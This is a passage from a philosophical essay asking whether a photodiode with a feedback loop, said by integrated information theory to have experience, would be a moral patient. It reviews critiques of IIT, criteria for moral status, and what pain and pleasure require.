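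Tononi accepted the result in an essay that Aaronson published with his own response. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi went further and said that a flat square grid of XOR gates is enough. (A two-input XOR gate turns on when exactly one of its inputs is on.) The Φ of such a grid is roughly the square root of the number of gates, so a million-by-million grid would have a Φ of about a million. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ however long it is.

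Tononi argued that common sense is a poor guide, since it once led people to believe that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson replied that if a thermometer showed boiling water to be colder than ice, we wouldn't conclude that boiling water is cold, because clear cases like boiling water fix what we mean by "hot". He thinks the meaning of "conscious" is fixed in the same way, by clear cases such as people who are awake, who are conscious, and walls, which are not.

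Tononi also wanted to test the theory against established facts, such as that the cerebellum contributes little or nothing to consciousness. Aaronson asked how Tononi knows this, since the cerebellum might have a separate consciousness that the rest of the brain can't report. If we dismiss that possibility because almost nobody believes it, we should be able to dismiss the conscious grid for the same reason.

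Tononi's remaining argument starts from the experience of looking at a blank wall. He argues that even empty space has a rich structure, with points that are near or far, left or right, and that a grid of gates has matching internal relations. Aaronson answered that a rope also looks structured, yet IIT denies experience to a line of gates.

I find Aaronson's point about the cerebellum the hardest to answer, because it requires only that both sides use the same standard of evidence, not that common sense is always right. His conclusion also affects the case for the photodiode, since almost nobody would have thought a photodiode has experience if not for IIT. Anyone who gives up the theory because of the grid loses the main reason to believe in the photodiode's experience.

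In a different defence, Barrett and colleagues agree that a large grid would have a very high Φ even with all its gates inactive, but deny that this amounts to a lot of consciousness. An inactive grid stays in the same state, so its experience would never change. According to IIT, that experience would be of an empty space, without even a sense of time passing. They suggest describing consciousness by several quantities, such as the average Φ over time, how much the contents vary, and how complex their structure is. The inactive grid would have a high average Φ, no variation and minimal complexity.

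This point about inactivity makes the grid less embarrassing for IIT, but it doesn't apply to Aaronson's circuit, which keeps changing state when it runs on its own output. Barrett and colleagues also concede that it may still be counterintuitive for a grid to have any consciousness. And they doubt that IIT could capture every important dimension of consciousness, such as the capacity for suffering. If they are right, even a reliable value of Φ would leave out something that many people think matters most morally.

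### The unfolding argument

Could an experiment show that a device with a loop has an experience and one without a loop has none? Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The unfolding argument*, say no. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Scientists can't observe another being's experience directly, so they infer it from reports and other behaviour.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feed-forward system that behaves in the same way.
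3. So any behavioural evidence that the recurrent system is conscious is equally good evidence that the feed-forward one is.
4. But IIT implies that the feed-forward system has no experience.

If the feed-forward system's behaviour is good evidence of experience, IIT is wrong about that system. If it isn't, behaviour cannot test the theory. Doerig and colleagues conclude that IIT and similar theories are "either false or outside the realm of science". *When philosophical nuance matters* points out that the argument also applies to recurrent processing theory, which likewise ties consciousness to feedback in the brain.

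IIT's proponents already knew about the equivalence in line 2. Tononi and Koch had written that a feed-forward system that copied a human brain's behaviour over a limited number of time steps would be a "perfect" zombie, which acts exactly like a person but feels nothing. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (Hanson and Walker, 2019) shows that some feed-forward copies need no extra states. This counts against the idea that Φ at least measures efficiency, which the usually larger size of such copies might suggest.

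The two-unit loop, in which A and B swap states at every step, is small enough to show how this can happen. Now build a second device from two units called X and Y. X is on whenever A and B would differ, and Y is on whenever A would be on. Writing 1 for on and 0 for off, we get:

| Loop now (A, B) | Loop next | Second device now (X, Y) | Second device next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
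| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In the second device, X never changes, and Y flips at every step if X is on. Y never affects X, so cutting the connections from Y to X makes no difference. Under IIT 3.0 the device therefore has a Φ of zero, while the loop has a Φ of 1. Yet both pass through four corresponding states in the same order, and anyone with the table can translate one into the other. Hanson and Walker conclude that Φ depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

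A defender of IIT can answer that the two devices differ physically, since the two parts act on each other only in the loop. The result also depends on the version of the theory. In the second device, X and Y each depend on their own previous state, so each should count as a monad under IIT 4.0. That device would then contain two minimal subjects, while the loop contains one.

He and colleagues give a more precise example of two systems that behave alike. Their recurrent network has an integrated information of 0.28 bits and its feed-forward counterpart has none, but the two respond identically to inputs at the delay the experimenters chose, so no number of trials that only set the input and read the output at that delay could tell them apart. Recording from one unit inside the network distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording from all four units does so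 after about four.

This supports one reply to the unfolding argument: scientists don't have to rely on behaviour alone, because they can look inside brains and already know a good deal about how brains are wired. Another reply, summarised in SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), is that many respectable theories make some untestable predictions and should be judged by the testable ones. Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021), in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*, argue that it is a mistake to assume that science should account only for objective properties.

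In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if experience can vary while everything a person says and does stays the same, we can't trust people's reports of their experiences. Because IIT's axioms about what experience is like rest on such reports, they conclude that the theory undermines its own starting point.

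Cerullo makes a related point with a thought experiment from Chalmers, in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with tiny machines that do the same job. A feed-forward program controls the machines by radio. IIT implies that the person's experience would disappear, either gradually or suddenly with the loss of a single neuron. Yet the person would go on saying that nothing had changed.

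IIT can be tested in humans despite the unfolding argument. Researchers can check whether people report experiences when certain loops in their brains are active, and if they never did, that would count heavily against the theory. We can open up a photodiode to find out whether it has a loop, but it makes no reports, so nothing we could record would show whether it has any experience. Applying IIT to photodiodes therefore requires assuming that the theory holds far outside the cases in which anyone has tested it.

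### The dispute over whether IIT is science

In June 2023 the Cogitate Consortium presented a test of IIT and one of its main rivals, global neuronal workspace theory. That theory holds that people become conscious of something when regions at the front of the brain broadcast it widely. Supporters of both theories had approved the design, as Zimmer (2025) recounts in the *New York Times*. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 267 volunteers looking at images, and found that each theory made some correct predictions and some wrong ones.

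That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had not tested the theory's central claims, and they objected to implications such as the possibility that plants are slightly conscious. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) also quotes their concerns about the practical consequences for the care of coma patients, the regulation of AI, stem cell research, tests on animals and organoids (small pieces of lab-grown tissue), and abortion.

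Many researchers who were not committed to IIT thought the letter went too far. Chalmers said that IIT has many problems but, as Down To Earth reported, compared the word "pseudoscience" to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's who has published criticisms of IIT, defended IIT in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*. He said in Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science* that a lack of decisive tests is a problem for every theory of consciousness. In the same article, a researcher who had tested IIT said that her team had falsified one of its predictions, which is difficult to do with a pseudoscience.

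The critics set out their case at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* (2025) that the attack exposed a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by the computations a system performs.

The ethical worries are reasonable, but they aren't evidence about which things are conscious, because IIT could be true even if the resulting duties might be very inconvenient. The worries do justify asking for strong evidence before anyone changes medical practice or the law because of a value of Φ. There is no such evidence for the photodiode. The Cogitate results concern human vision, and the psychologist Joel Snyder, one of the critics, pointed out that other theories could have produced the same predictions.

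### Panpsychism and "proto-consciousness"

Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, reject the charge that IIT is pseudoscience but think that its tendency towards panpsychism explains much of the hostility to it. Its proponents have described this tendency in different ways. Searle quoted Koch calling IIT "an elaborate version of panpsychism" and describing the air and the soil as full of consciousness. In their joint letter, however, Koch and Tononi stressed that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious, so you and I are each conscious but the United States is not.

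Barrett and colleagues think that the two descriptions are compatible. On their reading, IIT divides all of space and time into patches without gaps or overlaps, and each patch has its own experience. Nearly all of these experiences are minute. A heap of sand has no experience as a heap, but the matter in it belongs to many tiny subjects. Likewise, an ordinary one-way photodiode would not be a subject, but the matter inside it would belong to one or more. So anyone who worried about the tiny subjects in a photodiode would have to worry just as much about those in a pebble.

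For people who dislike the word "panpsychism", Barrett and colleagues suggest calling the smallest cases "proto-consciousness". They would keep "consciousness" for systems with complex enough structure and rich enough contents to be at least slightly comparable to a moment of ordinary waking life. They note that this could ease concerns about treating too many things as moral patients.

Cerullo had already proposed a similar label, protoconsciousness, in 2015. He defined it as experience without cognition, and suggested that IIT is a theory of this and not of the consciousness most scientists study. He also saw a practical difficulty. If the nerves of the gut turned out to have a high Φ, should a surgeon refuse to cut the vagus nerve to save a patient's life? And if an unresponsive patient had a high Φ, doctors still wouldn't know whether she was in pain.

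Calling the photodiode "proto-conscious" doesn't settle whether it has experience. If proto-consciousness is a very faint kind of experience, there is still something it is like to be a photodiode with a loop, and we need some other reason to think that it doesn't matter morally. If proto-consciousness involves no experience at all, we lose this reason to think the photodiode might matter morally, but IIT's claim that integrated information and experience are the same thing is false. Its defenders would then have to explain how much integrated information experience requires.

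## Whether a bare experience is enough for moral status

Suppose IIT is right, and a photodiode with a feedback loop has an experience that contains a single distinction. Whether crushing the photodiode would be bad for it depends on the argument's second premise, that whatever has experience is a moral patient. Even philosophers who agree that consciousness matters morally disagree about this premise.

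### The argument for sentientism

When Bentham asked in 1789 whether animals can suffer, he meant this to replace the questions of whether they can reason or talk. Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being with no capacity for suffering or enjoyment has no interests at all, which leaves nothing for anyone else to take into account. Their case for affective sentientism runs roughly like this:

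1. A being is a moral patient only if its life can go better or worse for it. (Philosophers call such a being a "welfare subject".)
2. Its life can go better or worse for it only if something can matter to it.
3. Nothing can matter to a being that never feels anything as good or bad.

It follows that a being with no capacity for pleasure or pain is not a moral patient, even if it is conscious.

Line 2 is close to the resonance constraint. The philosopher Peter Railton argued that nothing can be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to them at all, even if they were rational and aware. He added that nothing would be good or bad in a universe of stones, because nothing matters to a stone.

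Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, extends this reasoning to some conscious beings. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the sea floor and cannot move itself. It has sensations and even simple thoughts, such as "that is red", but it has no feelings about any of them, or about whether it goes on existing. Moving red things closer to the Blob or taking them away therefore neither benefits nor harms it. Smithies writes that "nothing matters for a Blob because nothing matters to a Blob". The photodiode is much simpler than the Blob, so if the argument rules out moral status for the Blob, it also does so for the photodiode.

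One might reply that being conscious is itself good for whatever is conscious. If so, switching on the second light would deprive the loop photodiode of a good, because under IIT 3.0 doing so ends the device's experience.

Smithies gives two reasons to doubt that consciousness is a good of this kind. First, he would have no preference between a permanent coma in which he experienced nothing and one in which he experienced a single monotonous tune for the rest of his life. Second, if consciousness had substantial value for its subject, that value would outweigh a mild enough pain. A creature whose only experience was such a pain would then have a life that was good for it overall, which seems wrong. The second argument is weaker against someone who thinks consciousness has only a minute value, since few people have firm views about a life that contains a minute good and an even smaller pain.

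### The Vulcans

Chalmers thinks affective sentientism is close to obviously false. His counterexample is the philosophical Vulcan, a more extreme version of the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. A Vulcan consciously perceives, thinks and acts, but never feels pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. It can still pursue projects, such as advancing science or helping those around it, because it judges them important. As far as Chalmers knows, no human is like this. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear or sadness, but she has plenty of positive experiences.

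Chalmers says it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive. He also thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and that a Vulcan's life matters about as much as a human's.

He supports these judgments with an argument about people whose pleasures and pains are all tiny. If these people matter as much as everyone else, it is hard to see how losing the last trace of feeling could make a huge moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, then people with muted emotions also seem to matter less than people with strong ones, which he also finds monstrous.

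Smithies replies that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a valuable artwork to shorten a commute, though neither is a welfare subject. They matter because of what they mean to welfare subjects, and the same could be true of Vulcans. Chalmers answers that even if we stipulate that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else, killing it still seems just as bad. The stipulation is fair, but it may be hard to keep to it while picturing the Vulcan as a scientist with colleagues and unfinished work.

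The two also disagree about whether Vulcans want anything. For Smithies, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure at the thought of having it, so Vulcans have no desires and no reasons of their own to act. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man who is simply disposed to turn on radios, with no wish to hear the news or music. Smithies thinks this man has no good reason to turn on a radio and does not really desire to. Chalmers answers that Vulcans are different because they judge their ends to be worth pursuing. He also cites neuroscientists who hold that "wanting" and "liking" depend on separate brain systems and that each can occur without the other.

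### What the Vulcan has and the photodiode lacks

If Vulcans matter morally, it could be because they are conscious, have goals and thoughts, or both. One way to find out is to imagine removing each feature in turn.

A zombie, in this sense, has goals but no consciousness. Chalmers would save one conscious human over five zombies. He is much less certain when the choice is between one conscious chicken and a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken to save the zombies, because he isn't sure that zombies don't matter and doesn't want to risk a moral disaster.

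A simplified Blob has no goals or thoughts, only occasional experiences of brightness. Chalmers is "somewhat inclined" to say that it has partial moral status, meaning that it matters for its own sake to some extent, because any experience may bring some acquaintance with things, and with it a capacity to engage meaningfully with the world. But he says this intuition is much weaker than his intuitions about feeling, thinking and acting, and he is open to its being wrong. If he had to exclude the Blob, he would require conscious feeling, thought or agency for moral status, and any one of the three would be enough.

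He also says that conscious thought and agency are what give the Vulcan moral status. So the Vulcan case, if it succeeds, shows that a moral patient need not feel pleasure or pain. It does not support the claim that any experience at all is enough for moral status, and the argument for the photodiode's moral status depends on that claim.

The photodiode is also a weaker candidate than the simplified Blob, which at least experiences brightness. According to IIT, the photodiode's experience is not of light or anything else in particular, so it is unclear what the device would be acquainted with. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a similar case, a creature that occasionally experiences blue and nothing else. In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl (2025) quotes Kagan's suspicion that mere experience "may not be enough".

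Luke Roelofs has proposed a compromise, motivational sentientism, which requires conscious states that can move a being to act. This view counts Vulcans as moral patients but not the simplified Blob. Chalmers prefers it to affective sentientism but worries that it still excludes too much. He imagines a "pure thinker" that thinks consciously about mathematics without any sensation, feeling or motivation, and he believes killing it would be a very serious wrong. The photodiode neither thinks nor has anything that moves it to act, so neither motivational sentientism nor the pure thinker case gives a reason to count it as a moral patient.

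### A welfare level of zero

One can argue that bare experience is enough for moral status without claiming that it is good for its subject. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that being conscious is what makes something a welfare subject, though he doubts that consciousness is a good in itself.

Lee's test case is Zero, a conscious being for whom nothing can ever be good or bad. He thinks Zero has a welfare level of zero, which is different from having no welfare level, just as a photon has an electric charge of zero while the colour red has no charge at all. One objection is that Zero can never become better or worse off. Lee answers with a being called Happy, whose only possible experience is a pleasure. Happy can't become better or worse off either, yet it is clearly doing well.

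Van der Deijl similarly asks us to choose between giving an unconscious robot a wide range of mostly pleasant experiences and giving the same range to a "Neutral", a being that is already conscious but has nothing good or bad in its life. He thinks choosing the robot would be unfair to the Neutral, because the Neutral already exists as a subject and would miss out, while the robot is not yet a subject who could miss out.

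These are good reasons to count some neutral beings, but they may not extend to the photodiode. A person's neutral experiences lie on a scale that also includes pleasant and unpleasant ones, while the photodiode's experience may not be on that scale, just as red is not on the scale of electric charge. Lee would answer that everything conscious has a welfare level, whatever its experiences are like. He concedes, however, that it is not obvious whether Zero is a welfare subject, and says we should accept whatever follows from the theory that best handles the clearer cases.

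The choice between treatments also differs for a photodiode. To give it pleasant experiences, an engineer would presumably have to build it into a much larger and more strongly integrated system, and under IIT this would end the loop's own experience. The treatment would create a new subject rather than help the old one, so the photodiode is more like the robot than like the Neutral.

If the photodiode is a moral patient whose welfare is always zero, nothing anyone does to it is better or worse for it. Its status could still affect how we compare whole populations, because Lee says that beings at level zero should count in a world's average welfare. If a world has 1,000 people with a welfare of 10 each, adding a million loop photodiodes leaves total welfare at 10,000 but lowers the average from 10 to about 0.01. Someone who judged outcomes by average welfare would therefore have a strong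 reason not to manufacture the devices. This conclusion is hard to believe, which counts against either using averages or including photodiodes in them.

### If experience is everywhere

If every electron has some experience, as panpsychism suggests, and any experience is enough for moral status, then moral patients are nearly everywhere. Gottlieb and Fischer (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Panpsychism*, conclude that panpsychism probably expands the moral circle a great deal but probably makes little practical difference. One reason to expect little practical difference is that an electron would presumably have the same kind of experience in a table as in the table's ashes, and nobody knows what would make that experience better. Lee thinks panpsychists who accept his theory can defend including such subjects in the moral circle the same way he defends including Zero.

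The practical consequences could be much larger if the simplest experiences felt good or bad. We would then have to ask whether matter contains more suffering than pleasure, and whether anything we do changes the balance. An affective sentientist can accept panpsychism without this worry by holding that experiences feel good or bad only in more complex beings.

Coleman (2025) writes in *Panpsychism's problem of evil?* that the panpsychist explanation of human consciousness seems to imply that each human organism contains various conscious subjects. Many panpsychists also believe that consciousness confers moral status, so they have reason to ask how those subjects are faring. Some panpsychists start with the universe as a whole and attribute consciousness to it, which would make the universe a candidate for moral status.

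Panpsychism's implications for the crushed photodiode depend on which things are conscious. If only fundamental particles are, crushing the device destroys no subject, because the particles survive. If every object is conscious, the photodiode and the boot that crushes it are both subjects.

### Criteria that leave experience out

Shepherd (2024), in *Sentience, Vulcans, and zombies*, observes that few philosophers think something can matter morally without consciousness. Bradford (2023), in *Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity*, argues that philosophers who require consciousness need a better reason for doing so, and calls it "consciousist" to require it without one. If she is right, a photodiode might qualify as a moral patient even if integrated information theory (IIT) is false.

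Biocentrism is the view that living things are moral patients because they have a good of their own. Plants, for example, flourish in sunlight, do badly when uprooted, and seem to have an interest in growing and spreading their seeds. On this view a bacterium is a moral patient, but a thermostat and a photodiode are not, because they aren't alive.

Lee objects that corporations, beehives and livers can also do well or badly. If talk of a corporation's welfare is only a metaphor, a biocentrist has to explain why talk of a plant's welfare is not. The obvious answer is that a plant is an organism, but Lee thinks this draws the line in the wrong place, because it includes bacteria and excludes a conscious artificial intelligence that could feel pain but had no metabolism. A biocentrist may accept that bacteria have moral status, and can make room for the artificial intelligence by saying that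 life is only one of several things sufficient for moral status. Lee also points out that people who care about plants don't need to call them welfare subjects. They can say that plants are valuable in themselves and that it is bad to destroy valuable things.

Delon argues in *Agential value* that agency is enough for moral status, with or without sentience, but that merely being alive is not. On his account, events are good for an agent when they promote its aims or involve exercising its agency, as in planning, exploring or playing.

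Simple forms of agency may be very widespread. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, describes an experiment in which researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses. Within three minutes the flowers produced sweeter nectar, which probably improves their chances of cross-pollination. He thinks all cellular life, including bacteria, detects what is going on around it and responds in ways that express a preference. But he concludes that agency without sentience does not matter morally. In his view, we discover which beings are sentient but decide where the boundary of moral concern lies. We learned to respect agency in human social life, and he sees less motivation to extend that respect to agents so unlike us. This position is reasonable, but by his own account no one has to adopt it.

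The thermostat is a harder case than the bacterium. On a permissive theory of desire, wanting something is just being disposed to bring it about, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees wants the room to be that temperature. Lee notes that someone could accept this and still deny that the thermostat benefits when the room warms up. It is also doubtful that the aim belongs to the thermostat, since its setting serves the people in the room, whereas a bacterium's activity keeps the bacterium itself going. Mogensen argues that some beings without consciousness are probably welfare subjects because their desires can be fulfilled, but he relies on more sophisticated theories of desire to avoid highly counterintuitive results.

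The photodiode fails even the permissive test. Its beep does not affect the light, and it does not work to reach or restore any state. The feedback loop does not make it seek light or avoid darkness either.

A more demanding criterion is being a person, which depends on higher capacities. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that autonomy can give a being moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, make a related case using two "moral powers" described by the political philosopher John Rawls. These are the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. For Rawls, anyone with both powers is a full and equal member of society.

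Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither a sense of justice nor a conception of the good requires experience. A sense of justice means acting from fair principles even when breaking them would benefit the agent, which they treat as a matter of how reliably the agent would keep to the principles as circumstances changed. A conception of the good doesn't have to mention feelings either, since an artist can be devoted to her work without caring whether she is happy. They don't believe that any current AI system has both powers, but they think a future one could have them without being conscious.

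A sentientist can object that nothing resonates with a being that feels nothing. One reply is that the resonance constraint is attractive because it respects each agent's authority over its own good, so it would be perverse to use it against an agent that can state and revise its aims. This may miss part of Railton's point about stones, which was that nothing matters to them, not that they lack authority. Even if the reply succeeds, it doesn't apply to a photodiode, which has no aims to state.

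They also imagine an unconscious AI system that has both moral powers and then receives an upgrade that gives it as much sentience as a shrimp and changes nothing else. If persons must be sentient, the upgrade turns something with the moral status of a chair into a full citizen. They think so small a change cannot make that much difference. This is a good reason not to rest personhood on a bare experience, though such an experience might still confer some lesser status.

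By this criterion, a bacterium, a thermostat and a photodiode are clearly not persons. They might still be moral patients, because a being can matter morally without the two powers. Rawls thought that animals lack both powers but that we still owe them compassion.

The following verdicts assume that the photodiode has a feedback loop and the bare experience that IIT attributes to it.

| Criterion | What it requires | Verdict on the photodiode |
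|---|---|---|
| Affective sentientism | A capacity for pleasure or pain | Not a moral patient |
| Motivational sentientism | Conscious states that can move a being to act | Not a moral patient |
| Conscious feeling, thought or agency | At least one of the three | Not a moral patient |
| Consciousness sentientism | A capacity for any experience | A moral patient, perhaps with only partial status |
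| Welfare level view | Experience, which brings a welfare level even if that level is zero | A moral patient with a welfare of zero |
| Biocentrism | Being alive | Not a moral patient |
| Agency | Aims, and the ability to act on them | No status on this ground |
| The two moral powers | A sense of justice and a conception of one's own good | Not a person, but possibly a moral patient on other grounds |

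## What pain and pleasure require beyond detecting and reacting

Affective sentientism excludes the photodiode because there is no sign that its experience, if it has any, feels good or bad. To check this, we need to know what a system must do to feel anything as good or bad. Withdrawing from harm isn't enough, because a spinal cord cut off from the brain still pulls a foot away from a pinch. Most of the further requirements researchers have proposed fit into a series of steps.

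### Six steps from a stimulus to a change of course

Imagine a crab that finds food beside a stinging anemone.

1. It detects the sting.
2. It reacts by pulling back its claw.
3. It rates the sting as bad for itself, and as more or less bad depending on how strong it is.
4. It weighs the sting against the food on one scale, and decides whether to stay.
5. It learns, and later avoids places that look like this one.
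6. Its behaviour as a whole changes. For the next hour it moves cautiously and treats unfamiliar shapes as threats.

The stages are listed in this order for convenience. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026) use a similar series for animal welfare in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*. They warn that evidence for one stage does not establish the others, and that nobody has validated the series as a causal sequence.

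Some people place feeling as early as step 2. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (Key, Zalucki and Brown, 2021) describes how the nineteenth-century physiologist Pflüger pulled the paw of a headless frog. The frog hid the paw under its belly and crouched, which Pflüger interpreted as fear. Goltz, who removed the forebrains of frogs soon afterwards, concluded that an observer cannot tell from an animal's response whether the animal feels it. Most researchers now agree with Goltz about reflexes.

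Step 3 introduces something like valence. The rating has to be positive or negative, since pleasant and unpleasant are opposites, and it has to come in degrees. It also has to be a passing state. The unpleasantness of a burn fades, while the knowledge that burns hurt stays in memory for years without hurting.

The physiologist Cabanac placed feeling at step 4. Animals choose between unlike things, such as food and warmth, as if adding up values on a single scale. According to *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, he proposed that consciously felt pleasure is the "common currency" that makes this possible. Such choices differ from reflexes. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* describes hermit crabs that flinched at the same voltage in good and bad shells but abandoned bad shells at a lower voltage than good ones.

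Consistent choices don't prove that an animal compares options using an internal currency. Suppose an animal always picks food over water, water over shelter, and food over shelter. An observer can summarise this by giving the three options values of 3, 2 and 1. But the animal might follow three separate rules, one for each pair, without assigning any values. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* calls the observer's summary a "formal" currency and an internal value that produces the choices a "mechanistic" one.

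The same article distinguishes a currency that operates when an animal decides from one that operates when it learns. For instance, a bitter taste might lower the stored value of a berry, and the animal could later pass the berry by without feeling or even calculating any value. So a creature could use ratings at step 5 while skipping step 4. Two of the best-known proposals about minimal feeling, by Ginsburg and Jablonka and by Feinberg and Mallatt, rely on learning.

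Step 6 is about how far the effects of a rating spread. In humans and many other animals, a bad mood draws attention to threats, makes bad memories easier to recall and makes the worse interpretation of an ambiguous cue more likely. Merker, and later Barron and Klein, look for feeling in a system that directs the whole animal, though they describe that system as a model of the body in its surroundings rather than a mood.

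Key and Brown think an animal could complete all six steps and feel nothing. They think that to feel anything, it would also need circuits that monitor and predict its own processing.

### Functional valence

Nobody can directly observe whether a rating is felt, so Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, asks instead about "functional valence". A state has functional valence if it plays the causal role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not the system consciously experiences it. Sinmez and colleagues use "affect" in much the same way, for positive or negative states that influence motivation, learning and action.

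On this approach, functional valence is necessary for sentience but not sufficient, because the state must also be conscious. A device with no state that plays the role of pain or pleasure therefore isn't sentient, even if IIT is right that it has an experience.

Williams notes that few theorists think valence is only a matter of how it feels. If it were, it might not need a causal role, and a photodiode's single experience could be blissful even if the bliss had no effect on anything. Nothing could support or refute this claim, and the same reasoning would allow the experience to be agony.

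The role itself is more demanding than a signal with a plus or minus sign. Williams starts with what he calls thin criteria, which resemble step 3: an internal state with a sign and an intensity, which arises in a regular way from certain conditions without anyone having to ask about it. His thicker criteria include these:

- The state motivates the system to get more of something or less of it, and a stronger state does so more strongly.
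- It can motivate action on the experience itself as well as on the world. A person with a headache may take a painkiller, which reduces the pain and leaves its cause alone.
- It helps to compare unlike options.
- It belongs to the system as its own state. An actor may keep track of a character's pain without being in pain.
- It biases attention, memory and judgment.

Theorists dispute some of these, and Williams treats the common currency only as a weak marker. A calm chess player can follow the changing value of a position with hardly any pleasure or displeasure, and brains seem to use several kinds of value signal, such as those used in forming habits, that have little to do with feeling. Desire also differs from valence, since a person can get something they badly wanted and feel nothing.

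Williams developed the criteria to assess large language models. He found that three recent studies had identified internal states that meet the thin criteria but had not tested for most of the thick ones. In one of the studies, a model used the same internal representations for its own apparent emotions as for those of the user and fictional characters, which looks more like tracking emotions than having them.

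### Pain that people don't mind

In 1928 Schilder and Stengel described a patient who barely reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or struck her with hard objects. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain*, she could tell sharp from dull all over her body but could not recognise that a painful stimulus was unpleasant. This condition, pain asymbolia, follows certain kinds of brain damage. Doctors have reported about 30 cases.

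Berthier and colleagues described six such patients in 1988. They could perceive painful stimuli and identify them as painful. Yet *Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* reports that they did not withdraw from the stimuli, and that their emotional reactions were absent or inappropriate. They also seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. In terms of the six steps, detection survived, but reaction and learning largely failed. The missing rating would explain both failures.

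People with asymbolia can feel pain without withdrawing from its source, while spinal cord injury can remove the sensation and leave the withdrawal reflex intact. Asymbolia also counts against inferring that an animal feels nothing because it does nothing, an inference Goltz considered fairly safe.

Philosophers disagree about what these patients have lost. Nikola Grahek argued that ordinary pain has a sensory part and an emotional, motivating part, and that asymbolia leaves only the first. Klein, in *What pain asymbolia really shows*, argues that the patients have lost a general capacity to care about their bodily integrity. On his view, the patients' relationship to their pain has changed, and asymbolia doesn't show that pain itself can lack motivating force. Five of Berthier's six patients also failed to react to verbal threats, which favours Klein's account. A threat causes no pain, so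 a missing component of pain would not explain this.

The evidence has weaknesses. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage in the six patients often extended beyond the insula, the fold of cortex that researchers had blamed for the deficit, and that nobody has replicated the link. This casts doubt more on where the deficit arises than on whether it exists. More seriously, many of the patients had trouble with language, which makes their reports hard to interpret. In a 1948 report, two patients said repeatedly that a pinprick did not hurt, even when it drew blood, so they may not have felt pain in the first place.

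Other cases partly make up for this. Patients on morphine often say their pain is still there but no longer bothers them. Their testimony isn't perfect either, since they are heavily drugged, but it is common and doesn't depend on a rare brain injury.

Part of the dispute is about what the word "pain" means. *Designing Brains for Pain* (Key and Brown, 2018) defines pain as an unpleasant feeling, so by that definition nobody can be in pain without minding it. But a patient who tells sharp from dull and reports what she feels has some sensation of the pin, whether or not we call it pain. If even a human brain can produce such a sensation without unpleasantness, we can't assume that a much simpler experience would be unpleasant.

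### Bad news or a command

Coninx distinguishes "indicative" theories, on which pain describes the state of the body, from imperativism, on which pain is a bodily command. Evaluativism uses the indicative approach to explain why pain is unpleasant. It holds that when a hot pan burns someone's hand, the pain represents the damage to the hand and also represents that damage as bad.

The obvious objection to evaluativism is that judging something to be bad need not feel bad. A person can believe that an earthquake long ago was terrible while feeling comfortable. Evaluativists such as Carruthers reply that the representation in pain is more basic than a judgment. This seems right, since a burn is unpleasant even to people who have never formed an opinion about burns. But evaluativists still have to explain why a basic representation of badness should hurt when a sophisticated one doesn't.

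Imperativists say that a pain's message is closer to "stop this!" than to "this is bad". This connects pain directly with action, which a description does not. But people can ignore a command, or hear one without finding it unpleasant, so imperativists have to explain why this command hurts. Klein, an imperativist, can say that a bodily command normally has force because people care about their bodies, and that people with pain asymbolia still receive the command but no longer care. Martínez's *Grahek-Style Imperativism* develops a version that stays closer to Grahek's account of asymbolia.

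Painkillers are hard for both views to explain. If the pain in a hand is a report of damage or a command to protect the hand, taking a pill neither repairs the damage nor obeys the command. Evaluativists and many imperativists treat the wish to be rid of the pain as secondary to the wish to protect the body. Barlassina and Hayward argue instead that an unpleasant experience commands its own reduction, with a content like "less of me!", and that pulling the hand away from a hot pan is a means to that end. Their account easily explains why people take painkillers, but it has to treat pulling the hand away, the more basic response, as derived.

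The two accounts are hard to tell apart in a simple machine. When a thermostat's switch closes, we could read the signal as "the room is too cold" or as "heat the room", because nothing in the device separates the description from the command. The thermostat doesn't suffer on either reading. Both accounts are mainly about how unpleasant experiences differ from other experiences, so they don't imply that every evaluation or command is felt.

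### Unlimited associative learning

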